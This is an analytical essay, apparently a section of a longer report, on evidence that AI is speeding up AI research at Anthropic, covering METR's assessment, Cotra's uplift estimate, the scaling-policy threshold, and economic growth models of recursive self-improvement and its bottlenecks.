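All of this concerns tasks with clear answers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, considers the finding significant but notes that nobody knows how well it applies to more complex work. The AECI rising twice as fast does not show that models are improving as quickly at open-ended research, such as the unpublished projects on which agents failed.

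People at Anthropic still led the research in October 2026, but the work went much faster than before, and METR's interviews are consistent with this. One researcher said that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, although staff saw "signs of life".

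### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report. METR could publish its overall conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the removed evidence included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast Anthropic's algorithms are improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but readers can't see how it reached that view.

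Anthropic told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason is fair, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would help anyone trying to do the same. But it also means that a company has more reason to hide the evidence as the speed-up grows.

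Publishing everything might not have settled the matter. METR wrote that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain. METR also disclosed possible sources of bias. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

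### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but it thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first rose. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the causes, and one interviewee thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

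nostalgebraist offers an explanation in which AI assistance need not have played any part: Anthropic may simply have got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI. If AI assistance had caused a second speed-up on top of the first, one might expect the best models in the industry to be improving at four times the original pace by now. Instead, each company seems to have doubled its pace once.

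METR partly agrees with this about 2025 but thinks AI assistance has since become the main cause. That could happen if the gains from the new method faded as AI's help grew, keeping the overall pace about the same. The public data cannot confirm this, because a straight trend line looks the same whatever is sustaining it. Anthropic's faster pace has lasted, but that does not show that AI is the cause, since on nostalgebraist's reading OpenAI's pace also lasted after a speed-up that AI agents had not caused. The evidence for a speed-up at Anthropic is therefore considerably better than the public evidence for its cause.

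### Cotra's argument for a tenfold uplift

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concludes that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, researchers may be working about ten times faster. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Cotra treats capability as effective compute, the product of training computation and the efficiency of algorithms. This assumes that twice as many AECI points a year means effective compute is growing twice as fast. Training computation did not grow any faster, so better algorithms must account for the whole increase. Suppose that algorithms and computation each used to supply half of the growth. For total growth to double while computation contributes the same amount as before, the contribution from algorithms must triple, from a half to one and a half times the original total.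 If algorithms used to supply two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it are both uncertain.

Next, she assumes that labour and computing power for experiments matter equally in finding better algorithms, and that the supply of computing power has grown no faster than usual. Under the Cobb-Douglas formula, the pace of discovery then rises only with the square root of labour. To find improvements two to three times as fast, researchers must work four to nine times as fast.

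Her last step accounts for ideas getting harder to find. In the past, hiring and new chips grew fast enough to make up for this. When progress doubles, researchers use up the easy ideas sooner, but the company does not hire any faster, so AI must provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. Cotra estimates that after several months the necessary uplift would be about tenfold, with much uncertainty in both directions. She compares this to putting the researchers in a bubble where ten days pass for every day outside. Having ten times as many employees would achieve less than that, because they would duplicate work and have to coordinate.

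The calculation magnifies any error in METR's estimate. The table applies the first two steps to the figures METR considered plausible, assuming that algorithms previously accounted for half of progress and that AI caused the whole speed-up.

| Overall pace, compared with before | Pace of algorithmic progress | Research uplift needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 |
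| 2 times | 3 times | 9 |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 |

Kwa's estimate for the second quarter, about 2.5, would fit an overall speed-up of about 1.3. The estimate does not necessarily conflict with Cotra's figure for the autumn, because models had improved by then and Kwa counted only help with coding. But code alone could hardly produce a tenfold uplift, since under Kwa's basic formula that would take a hundred times as much code as before AI. Most of the uplift would have to come from AI helping researchers to design experiments, interpret results and decide what to do next, and there is less public evidence about that kind of help.

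Cotra finds support in an informal poll of Anthropic's staff, who said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster in October. They voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. The 2025 trial is another reason not to rely on it much. If the uplift really is near ten, the feedback loop is already strong, but that wouldn't show that the loop will strengthen itself. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes METR's findings as only moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion.

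### The "dramatic acceleration" threshold

The size of the speed-up also matters for Anthropic's safety rules. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as a voluntary framework for dealing with catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of progress due to AI. According to Cotra's summary, reaching the threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect its models to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The automation of research, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause.

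METR (2026) had already criticised Anthropic's reasoning about automated research in May. It agreed with the company's February risk report that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, but found the report's evidence inadequate. The staff survey was too small and poorly framed, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research well before it automated all of it.

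In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, and that it was less confident of this than before, as Benzinga (2026) reported. Brinsa reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but said they might already have crossed the threshold.

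Some of the disagreement may come from the choice of comparison. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI caused 80% of the increase, then without AI it would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be (2/1.2), which is less than a doubling. The policy's baseline is also the fastest rate that Anthropic had previously sustained, so METR's comparison would overstate the speed-up if progress was slow before October 2025.

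Cotra concluded on 6 November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In a draft prospectus for selling its shares, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" it. On 9 November, Anthropic said in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think this model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it announced in an amended prospectus that the company had met it. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be right, because the system card assesses a single model and the prospectus assesses the direction of the company's research. Anthropic based its decision on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, not on what it has observed from current ones. The policy allows this because it counts expected progress as well as observed progress, but the announcement is therefore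 partly a forecast.

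## Whether AI that improves AI would accelerate

METR's finding that Anthropic roughly doubled its pace is consistent with two very different outcomes. AI could keep speeding up the research that improves it, with each doubling leading to another. Alternatively, the remaining problems could get harder faster than AI's help grows, and progress would level off or slow down. Economists have a model of these opposing effects, which they developed for ordinary research and later applied to AI.

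In a 2026 note, METR researchers Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham point out that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask instead about self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress keeps speeding up even if a company hires nobody and adds no chips.

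### The growth model

Let A be the efficiency of AI software. If A doubles, a company needs half as much computation to reach a given level of ability. Let E be research effort, meaning the number of researchers adjusted for how good they are. In the model, A rises at the rate

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

The exponent λ accounts for duplicated work. If λ were 1, twice as many researchers would make twice as much progress. Researchers working at the same time often try the same things, so λ is usually below 1. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers make about 1.5 times as much progress.

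The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives its growth rate, E^λ / A^β. If the number of researchers stays the same, each doubling of A divides the growth rate by 2^β, which is a drop of about a quarter when β is 0.4.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, is the standard evidence that ideas get harder to find. Sustaining the same rate of progress in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development has taken far more research labour over time. With human researchers, growth therefore fades unless the research workforce keeps growing.

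Full automation would let the workforce grow without hiring. The researchers would be copies of an AI model, and software that was twice as efficient would let a company run twice as many copies on the same chips. E would then rise in proportion to A, and the growth rate would become

(1/A) dA/dt = c × A^(λ−β),

where c is a constant. Each doubling of A enlarges the workforce, which multiplies the pace by 2^λ, and uses up easy ideas, which divides it by 2^β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, continues at the same rate if they are equal, and fades if λ is smaller. The ratio λ/β is the returns to research effort, r, so the condition for acceleration is r > 1.

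Some papers use r for the exponent on A in the formula for dA/dt, which is 1 + λ − β under full automation. The threshold is still 1, but when λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and λ/β is 1.5.

Suppose A is tripling every year (a continuous growth rate of 1.1 a year) when full automation arrives, and λ is 0.6. The table gives the pace of progress as a multiple of the starting pace.

| Years after full automation | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.7 (r = 0.86) |
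|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 2.9 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 8.3 | 0.69 |

With β at 0.4, progress becomes ten times as fast after about four years, and the formula gives an infinite pace about half a year later. But after two years progress is not yet twice as fast, so a company heading for runaway acceleration could look much like one with a modest speed-up.

No real process reaches infinity. Economists have tested this kind of model on growth of a few per cent a year, and it may not hold for enormous amounts of research labour, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and chip speed is limited. In the example, A has risen 100,000-fold by the time progress is ten times as fast. At some point AI would approach computational and physical limits and r would fall below 1, but nobody knows how far away those limits are. The model also treats progress as continuous,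 so it leaves out generation time, which Forethought has modelled separately.

### Where the figure of a year and a half comes from

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives a much faster result. If r stayed at recent central estimates and no other bottleneck appeared, AI progress would be ten times as fast as today within about 1.5 years of full automation.

The calculation in the paper's supplement uses a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, which are averages over three areas of AI research, and starts with a doubling of A that takes 4.5 months. The difference between λ and β is 0.39, so each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The second takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. Nine doublings take about 17 months, by which time the pace has risen slightly more than tenfold.

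In this calculation r is about 1.4, lower than the 1.5 in the example that took four years. The ratio of λ to β determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference between them and on the starting pace. If A were only tripling each year at the start, with the same λ and β, progress would reach ten times its starting pace after just over two years.

The value of λ is the hardest part to believe. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers would make progress 2.6 times as fast, as if researchers helped one another far more than they duplicated one another's work. Yet Chan and colleagues list duplicated effort among the forces working against an explosion. If λ and β were both half as large, r would be the same, but reaching the tenfold pace would take about 32 months.

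The calculation also assumes that research effort grows in proportion to software efficiency. This is natural when models become cheaper to run, because a company can run more of them. When models become cheaper to train, the company gets better researchers rather than more of them, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that treating the two as equivalent is "potentially questionable." The error could go either way. For example, a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius, in which case gains in ability would be worth more than the calculation assumes.

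The estimate is too cautious because it starts from today's pace and leaves out how much full automation would itself enlarge the workforce. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about ten trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens to do what a person does in a working day. That would be enough for 20 million AI researchers, give or take a factor of ten, while frontier companies now employ thousands of people.

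A workforce that large could cause a burst of progress even if r were below 1, though the burst could not sustain itself. If β is 0.7 and λ is 0.6, automation would have to make the workforce about 46 times as large to make progress ten times as fast overnight. The pace would start falling immediately, but after a year it would still be nearly five times the old one, and that year would have brought almost seven years of progress at the old rate. Experiments also need chips, which would not multiply along with the researchers, so a real burst would probably be smaller. Still, an r below 1 would not by itself rule out years of progress within months.

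### How researchers estimate r

If software efficiency has been growing at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Suppose efficiency doubles every six months. If the number of researchers doubles every year, r is 2. If the number of researchers also doubles every six months, r is 1.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson collected efficiency measurements from several areas of AI. The computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a fixed standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, so efficiency doubled every 16 months. For language models, training efficiency doubled about every 8 months, with a 95% interval of 5 to 14 months. The cost of running a language model of fixed ability halved about every 3.6 months, although some of that came from cheaper hardware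 and lower profit margins.

Eth and Davidson estimated that efficiency doubles about every six months, for both training and running AI. They judged that it was probably growing faster than the number of researchers, which puts r above 1. But they also cited a survey of algorithms in general, in which nearly half of the families had hardly improved over several decades. If AI moved to a very different kind of algorithm, past rates of improvement might be a poor guide.

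Chan and colleagues take their estimates from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments* (2025). The central values of r for three areas of AI research lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90% intervals are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2, so two of the three include values at which progress would fade.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort by counting the people who had published papers in each area. This leaves out researchers in neighbouring areas whose ideas also helped. The omission distorts their estimate of r only if the number of those researchers grew at a different rate than the number they counted, and nobody knows whether it did.

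Growth in computing power is a more serious problem for these estimates, which all come from years when AI companies were rapidly adding chips. Some inventions, such as the transformer, help large training runs much more than small ones. Some of the progress credited to researchers may therefore have depended on extra chips, and r would be lower if the supply of chips stopped growing. But most of the estimates leave out improvements made after pretraining, such as teaching models to use tools, and including these could raise r.

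Cunningham and colleagues use an r of about 1, which is the threshold. They take an estimate that pretraining efficiency triples each year and assume that research inputs, including chips for experiments, also triple. The highest estimate of efficiency growth they list, made by Ho in 2026, covers every stage of training and is tenfold a year, which would raise r to 2.1 if inputs still tripled. Most central estimates of r are at or above 1, but the evidence is weak enough that a value below 1 would not be surprising.

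Garicano and Imas are more sceptical. Smith reports that they fitted their own model and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. This means only that β is above zero, which does not rule out acceleration. In the estimates behind the figure of 1.5 years, β is about 1 and r is still well above the threshold. Their other reason for doubt is that the cost of each unit of progress is rising, but this is weak evidence too. If the unit is a point on a scale like the ECI, the cost would rise at any r while people do the research, because each point requires the same percentage rise in efficiency and therefore a fixed percentage increase in effort.

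### Partial automation

The model so far applies to a company where AI does all the research, a stage no company has reached. According to figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1% of Anthropic's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August.

Cunningham and colleagues model the period before full automation. In their model, more efficient software makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and the extra effort makes software more efficient. The strength of the loop is the product of these three effects, and acceleration sustains itself if

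r × (increase in research effort per ECI point) × (ECI points per unit of efficiency) > 1.

They set r at 1 and estimate from Epoch AI's data that the ECI rises by 6.5 points each time effective compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or 4.5 points per doubling. The remaining term must therefore be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so each extra ECI point has to raise research productivity by about 15%. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

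The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. If AI has since made Anthropic's researchers four times as productive, as they reported in the spring, the average gain is about 9% per point. By this calculation, the loop was a little over half as strong as it needed to be.

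Whether AI that improves AI would accelerate is very sensitive to the inputs. The table shows the strength of the loop for several values of research uplift, first with the efficiency growth that Cunningham and colleagues used and then with Ho's higher estimate. Acceleration sustains itself when the loop's strength is above 1.

| Research uplift since February 2025 | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows tenfold each year |
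|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 1.6 times | 0.19 | 0.40 |
| 2.5 times | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.2 |

With a fourfold uplift and tenfold growth in efficiency, the loop would already be past the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Uplift also overstates the gain in research effort, since labour is only one input. Under Greenblatt's formula, the gain per point would fall from 9% to about 5%.

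The average also doesn't show how the gains have changed over time. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the first eight of the 16 points brought no gain and the last eight brought the whole fourfold uplift, recent models would have added about 17% per point, which is above the threshold. Researchers would need to know how much each new model adds to find out whether this has happened, and companies have not published that.

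Companies have not published how they divide their research spending either. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. This hardly affects the calculation if the share was still small, but if it was large, research effort is growing much faster than Cunningham and colleagues assumed, and r is lower.

### Naam's estimate, before and after METR's report

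Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimates that the loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He still expects AI to improve faster than nearly any other technology has. He cites a model from the Elasticity Institute, Cunningham and colleagues' research group, for the loop's strength.

A loop that is 5 to 10 times too weak has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2. With Cunningham and colleagues' inputs, this corresponds to a research uplift of only 1.3 to 1.6 since early 2025. Naam's other arguments suggest that AI has added little to research so far. According to Smith's summary of them, AI automates only short chunks of the research process in OpenAI's data, and large swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe. In the growth model, ineffective swarms would mean a low λ.

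Naam and Chan's group disagree mainly about whether today's loop shows how a fully automated one would behave. The 1.5-year estimate is based on the assumption that research effort will rise in proportion to software efficiency, which makes the strength of the loop equal to r, or about 1.4. Naam estimates the strength from current data, collected while people still do much of the work, and doubts that even fully autonomous AI would cause a runaway. They largely agree about the present. Chan and colleagues cite the same economic model to support their view that AI has not yet reached the threshold, but they think newer systems are getting close to it.

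The dispute is therefore about whether each further gain in ability will add more to research than the last one, or less. Naam expects less, because of diminishing returns. So far, successive models have helped researchers more and more, which is evidence against his view. There is also reason to expect the loop to strengthen late. If people must still do a tenth of the work, then by Amdahl's law no number of AI researchers can make the whole more than ten times as fast. That limit disappears only when AI can do the last tenth, so the loop could be weak during partial automation and still become strong afterwards. A forecast of an explosion thus depends on automating the tasks that AI now does worst.

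Naam published his essay on 27 September 2026, before METR reported on Anthropic. METR's findings are strong evidence against his view that progress had not yet accelerated, at least at Anthropic and for tasks with clear answers.

METR's report also makes an uplift of 1.3 to 1.6 hard to defend. If AI was the only cause, Cotra's method gives an uplift of about nine for METR's central estimate and 2.6 for the low end of its range. Naam's estimate could not be reconciled with an uplift of nine. It could nearly be reconciled with 2.6, because models had gained more ECI points by October and the uplift that fits the estimate would have risen with them.

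But a faster pace does not mean the loop sustains itself. Self-sustaining acceleration has to continue without more people or chips, and Anthropic was still adding both. Even an uplift of nine, spread over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8, would give the loop a strength of 0.9 if r is 1. METR's findings therefore suggest that Naam's estimate of the gap is too large, but they do not show that the gap has closed.

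### Loops through chips and money

Software research also benefits from progress elsewhere. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several fields of research that help one another, along with an economy in which higher output pays for more research. In their model, growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if no single loop is strong enough alone.

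Suppose that a 1% improvement in AI software makes software advance 0.7% faster and chips 0.5% faster, and that a 1% improvement in chips makes chips advance 0.7% faster and software 0.5% faster. Progress in either field alone would slow, because a 1% improvement speeds up that field by less than 1%. But if both improve by 1%, each advances 1.2% faster, and growth accelerates. With more fields, these effects can be put in a table, and growth accelerates if the table's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of their combined strength, exceeds 1.

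In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues found that fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produced infinite growth within six years. This result held even when some tasks were hard to automate, as long as AI took over the others fast enough. As with the simpler model, infinite growth suggests that the mathematics no longer describes anything real. The simulation also assumes that AI can do all software research.

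Forethought roughly estimates the odds that each loop could sustain acceleration by itself at about 50% for software, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. These are judgements rather than measurements. The loops with the best odds are also the slowest, because a company can use better software almost immediately, while better chips depend on factories that take years to build. An acceleration that needed the chip loops could still transform the world, but probably not within months.

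The financial loop already operates inside AI companies, which can buy more chips as their revenue grows. Cunningham and colleagues note that revenue has been growing about threefold a year, but that investors still provide most of the money. For now, the loop's strength depends partly on what investors expect AI to become.

### Spurts and narrow acceleration

A loop can pass the threshold for a while and then fall below it. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If both parts use the same amount of computation, eliminating all the computation in one only halves the total. Progress would surge while AI worked on that part and then stall until AI could improve the other. Some parts can also only improve so much. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

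A temporary acceleration is most likely where results take little time and computing power to check, as when engineers make a model run faster. New network designs take much more of both to test. A company could therefore see a real acceleration on its own measures for a year or so and wrongly expect it to continue.

AI could improve faster and faster at AI research without doing so at much else. Cunningham and colleagues separate the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI needs only the narrow ones to keep speeding up AI research. If broad abilities depend on data that better algorithms cannot supply, AI might solve old mathematical problems and find new materials by computation while improving slowly at messier work. People would then still lead discovery in many fields, even after a self-sustaining acceleration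 in AI research had begun.

Even an AI that was good only at improving algorithms might discover one that learns from very few examples, or one that keeps learning while people use it. Either could quickly spread the gains to other fields. In their note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham do not find overwhelming evidence for any of the factors that might slow progress, and they say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

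## Compute, data and training time as limits on the feedback loop

In the basic growth model, better software supplies more AI researchers and nothing else runs short. A real company would also need chips for experiments, data to train on, and time to train each new model. A shortage of any of these could weaken the feedback loop. Some shortages would stop an explosion, while others would only limit how far it went.

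### Computing power for experiments

Testing new ideas in AI takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. Automating researchers would not add chips, so millions of automated researchers would have to share the existing supply.

How much extra research labour could speed up progress when chips are scarce depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily research labour can replace computing power. Researchers can save computing power by designing experiments carefully, picking the most promising ones and stopping failures early. If σ is above 1, these savings can offset a shortage of chips indefinitely, and progress accelerates as long as r is above 1. If σ is below 1, the pace has a ceiling that adding researchers cannot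 raise.

Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, calculated how much AI progress could speed up if research labour grew without limit while computing power stayed fixed. If labour and computing power matter equally at the start, the maximum pace is 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times the starting pace, where σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two (how easily one can replace the other) and is below 1.

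| σ | Fastest possible pace with today's chips |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 5 times |
| 0.8 | 16 times |
| 0.9 | 512 times |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in US manufacturing, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.7. If the same value held for researchers and compute in AI research, an unlimited supply of perfect researchers would make software improve only about five times as fast, and the pace would then fall as ideas got harder to find.

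When σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but an explosion requires a higher r. In *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two thirds of research spending. Automation would multiply only the remaining third, so r would have to exceed 3 instead of 1. Their central estimates of r, between 1.2 and 1.9, are all well below 3. The case for a software-driven explosion therefore depends on σ at least as much as on r.

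### Whitfill and Wu's opposite results

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ from the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024, using 27 yearly observations of wages, staff numbers, chip prices and computing power. σ is 2 if a company uses 2% more computing per employee when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages.

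Their first version of the model counts raw computing power and gives a σ of 2.58, so labour could easily replace chips. The second counts how many experiments as large as a frontier training run a company could afford, and gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative σ, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing unless the number of large experiments also rises.

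The results differ because chip prices fell steeply relative to wages, while training runs grew so quickly that the cost of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages did. In both versions, companies spent a growing share of their money on computing. That growing share means companies are using computing in place of other things if its price is falling, but that they probably can't do without it if its price is rising.

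The contrast remained when Whitfill and Wu excluded the early years, excluded 2024 or used only DeepMind's data. But calculating chip prices another way lowered the first estimate to 0.89, below the threshold.

Their data are weakest on research computing, which they could not observe. They assumed that it was always a third of training computing, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's computing implies a ratio of nine to one, although the two sources may define research differently. A wrong ratio would cancel out of the calculation if it stayed constant. But a constant ratio means that the number of frontier-sized experiments never changes in the data, so the second estimate is weak evidence of what would happen if that number changed. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

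Davidson has a good argument against a σ near zero. Training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of chips, so the number of frontier-sized experiments anyone could run has fallen over the past decade. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithms should have improved more slowly, but they did not. A commenter adds that the formula also limits the gains from adding compute to a fixed staff. With a low σ, a company with today's staff but only an abacus could never become more than a few times faster, however many chips it bought, which seems absurd.

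Davidson thinks σ for AI research is probably between 0.83 and 1, which would put the ceiling at 32 times the current pace or higher. He guesses a 10% to 40% chance that effective compute could rise 100,000-fold in less than a year without new hardware. He wrote the essay quickly and says he could easily change his mind.

### Evidence that could settle the dispute

The most direct test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and measure how much progress each makes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI agents as the labour to cut the cost, or asking research managers how much faster they would work with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

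Small changes in the number of researchers would reveal little about σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power. If the two start out equally important, doubling the researchers makes research 1.41 times as fast when σ is 1 and 1.38 times as fast when σ is 0.7, a difference no manager could detect. With a hundred times as many researchers, the figures are 10 and 3.7. AI agents make an experiment of that size affordable for the first time.

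To choose between Whitfill and Wu's two versions, researchers also need to know how well small experiments predict large training runs. If the predictions are good, researchers should count raw computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining algorithms have improved by a factor of 2.5 a year at frontier scale but only 1.5 at small scale. This favours the sceptics, because a software-driven explosion would have to happen without the extra chips that made training runs larger.

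AI's growing skill at choosing experiments weakens the case that compute will limit the feedback loop, because better choices get more progress from each chip. Jaffe and Sherburn found that this skill has recently doubled with every 4.6-point gain on the ECI. They used that figure to replace an earlier assumption of about 8 points in the AI Futures Model, a simulation of AI progress. The share of simulations in which better research judgement alone made each doubling of AI's contribution faster than the last rose from 51% to 88%. This result assumes that the recent rate continues, and they measured that rate on tasks with quick, reliable scores.

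### Generation time

Even with enough chips, a company has to wait for a better model before that model can help build the next one. In a paper for Forethought, Toby Ord examines how this wait, called the generation time, limits an explosion in AI progress. Economic models usually treat improvement as continuous, so each tiny gain immediately speeds up the next. Under that assumption, growth only slightly faster than exponential can reach infinity at a finite date.

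Progress that comes in steps is much harder to make go vertical, because the generation time must shrink towards zero, as in the earlier example where each generation took half as long as the last. If every generation takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number can fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount. The generation time must also shrink fast enough. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so progress never goes vertical.

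Growth can still be faster than exponential. Suppose each generation takes three months, and the gain in efficiency doubles each time.

| Months | Gain in this generation | Efficiency compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 times | 2 |
| 6 | 4 times | 8 |
| 9 | 8 times | 64 |
| 12 | 16 times | 1,024 |

If the gain stayed at twofold, efficiency would be only 16 times higher after a year. The growth in the table is faster than any exponential, but efficiency is still finite on every date. A company would also have three months to examine each model before the next one arrived.

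A minimum time between model generations prevents the pace of AI progress from becoming infinite, but does little to prevent a very fast acceleration. The calculation behind the forecast of a tenfold pace within 1.5 years includes no such minimum. In that calculation, the pace reaches ten times its starting level after about 17 months and becomes infinite after 19. If the gain in each three-month cycle depended only on the model available at its start, the same inputs would give almost six times the starting pace after 18 months and 14 times after 21, so the tenfold pace would arrive only about four months later.

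Ord thinks a likely course is for progress to accelerate while AI shortens the loop, then continue at a steady, much faster rate once the loop can't get any shorter. If AI cut the loop from twelve months to three and each generation still doubled efficiency, progress would become four times as fast and then stop accelerating. Progress would eventually level off near some limit on what AI can do. Ord points out that even a constant tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress each year.

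Ord also warns that some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. METR's time horizon would become infinite if a model never failed at the kind of task METR tests. That model could still be bad at learning from a few examples or at having original ideas. He suggests requiring companies to report their generation times for both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

### Ways round a long training run

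Companies can improve a model without repeating its pretraining by training it further on particular skills, giving it better tools or changing the software around it. OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games by changing how the model stored its memory. Some of these changes take seconds to try, so a loop built on them could be very fast. But Ord expects such a loop to stop producing gains soon if the model stays the same, because the surrounding software is only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

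More efficient training could shorten the main loop. If a method halves the computation needed, a company could train the same model in about six weeks instead of three months. But competition may push it to keep the run at three months and train a better model. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* cites a 2025 forecast that frontier training runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027, though that wouldn't necessarily make them shorter.

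Extrapolating from small experiments saves time and chips. If a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, a company can run a thousand of them with the chips needed for one full-size test. In Whitfill and Wu's model, however, a fixed thousandfold advantage does not change whether an explosion happens. It raises the pace of progress once, and the number of large experiments still limits that pace. To escape the limit, AI would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller tests were enough. AI models already learn a lot from small tests, but nobody has shown that they can keep making the tests smaller.

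### How far research can run in parallel

The basic growth model uses λ to allow for some wasted effort when many AI researchers work in parallel, but it sets no limit on how fast a large enough workforce could make progress. With λ at 0.6, a million times as many researchers would make progress about 4,000 times as fast. Ten years of research would then fit into less than a day, which is too little time to finish even one large training run.

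Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, adds a limit on how many researchers can work usefully at the same time. He gives the example of a robot factory that wants to double its productivity. No number of engineers could do it in ten minutes, because they have to find an improvement, install it and test it before they know what to change next. AI experiments are similar because each step of a training run starts from the result of the previous step. Extra chips allow more runs at the same time but can't remove the sequence within each run, though faster chips could shorten the time it takes.

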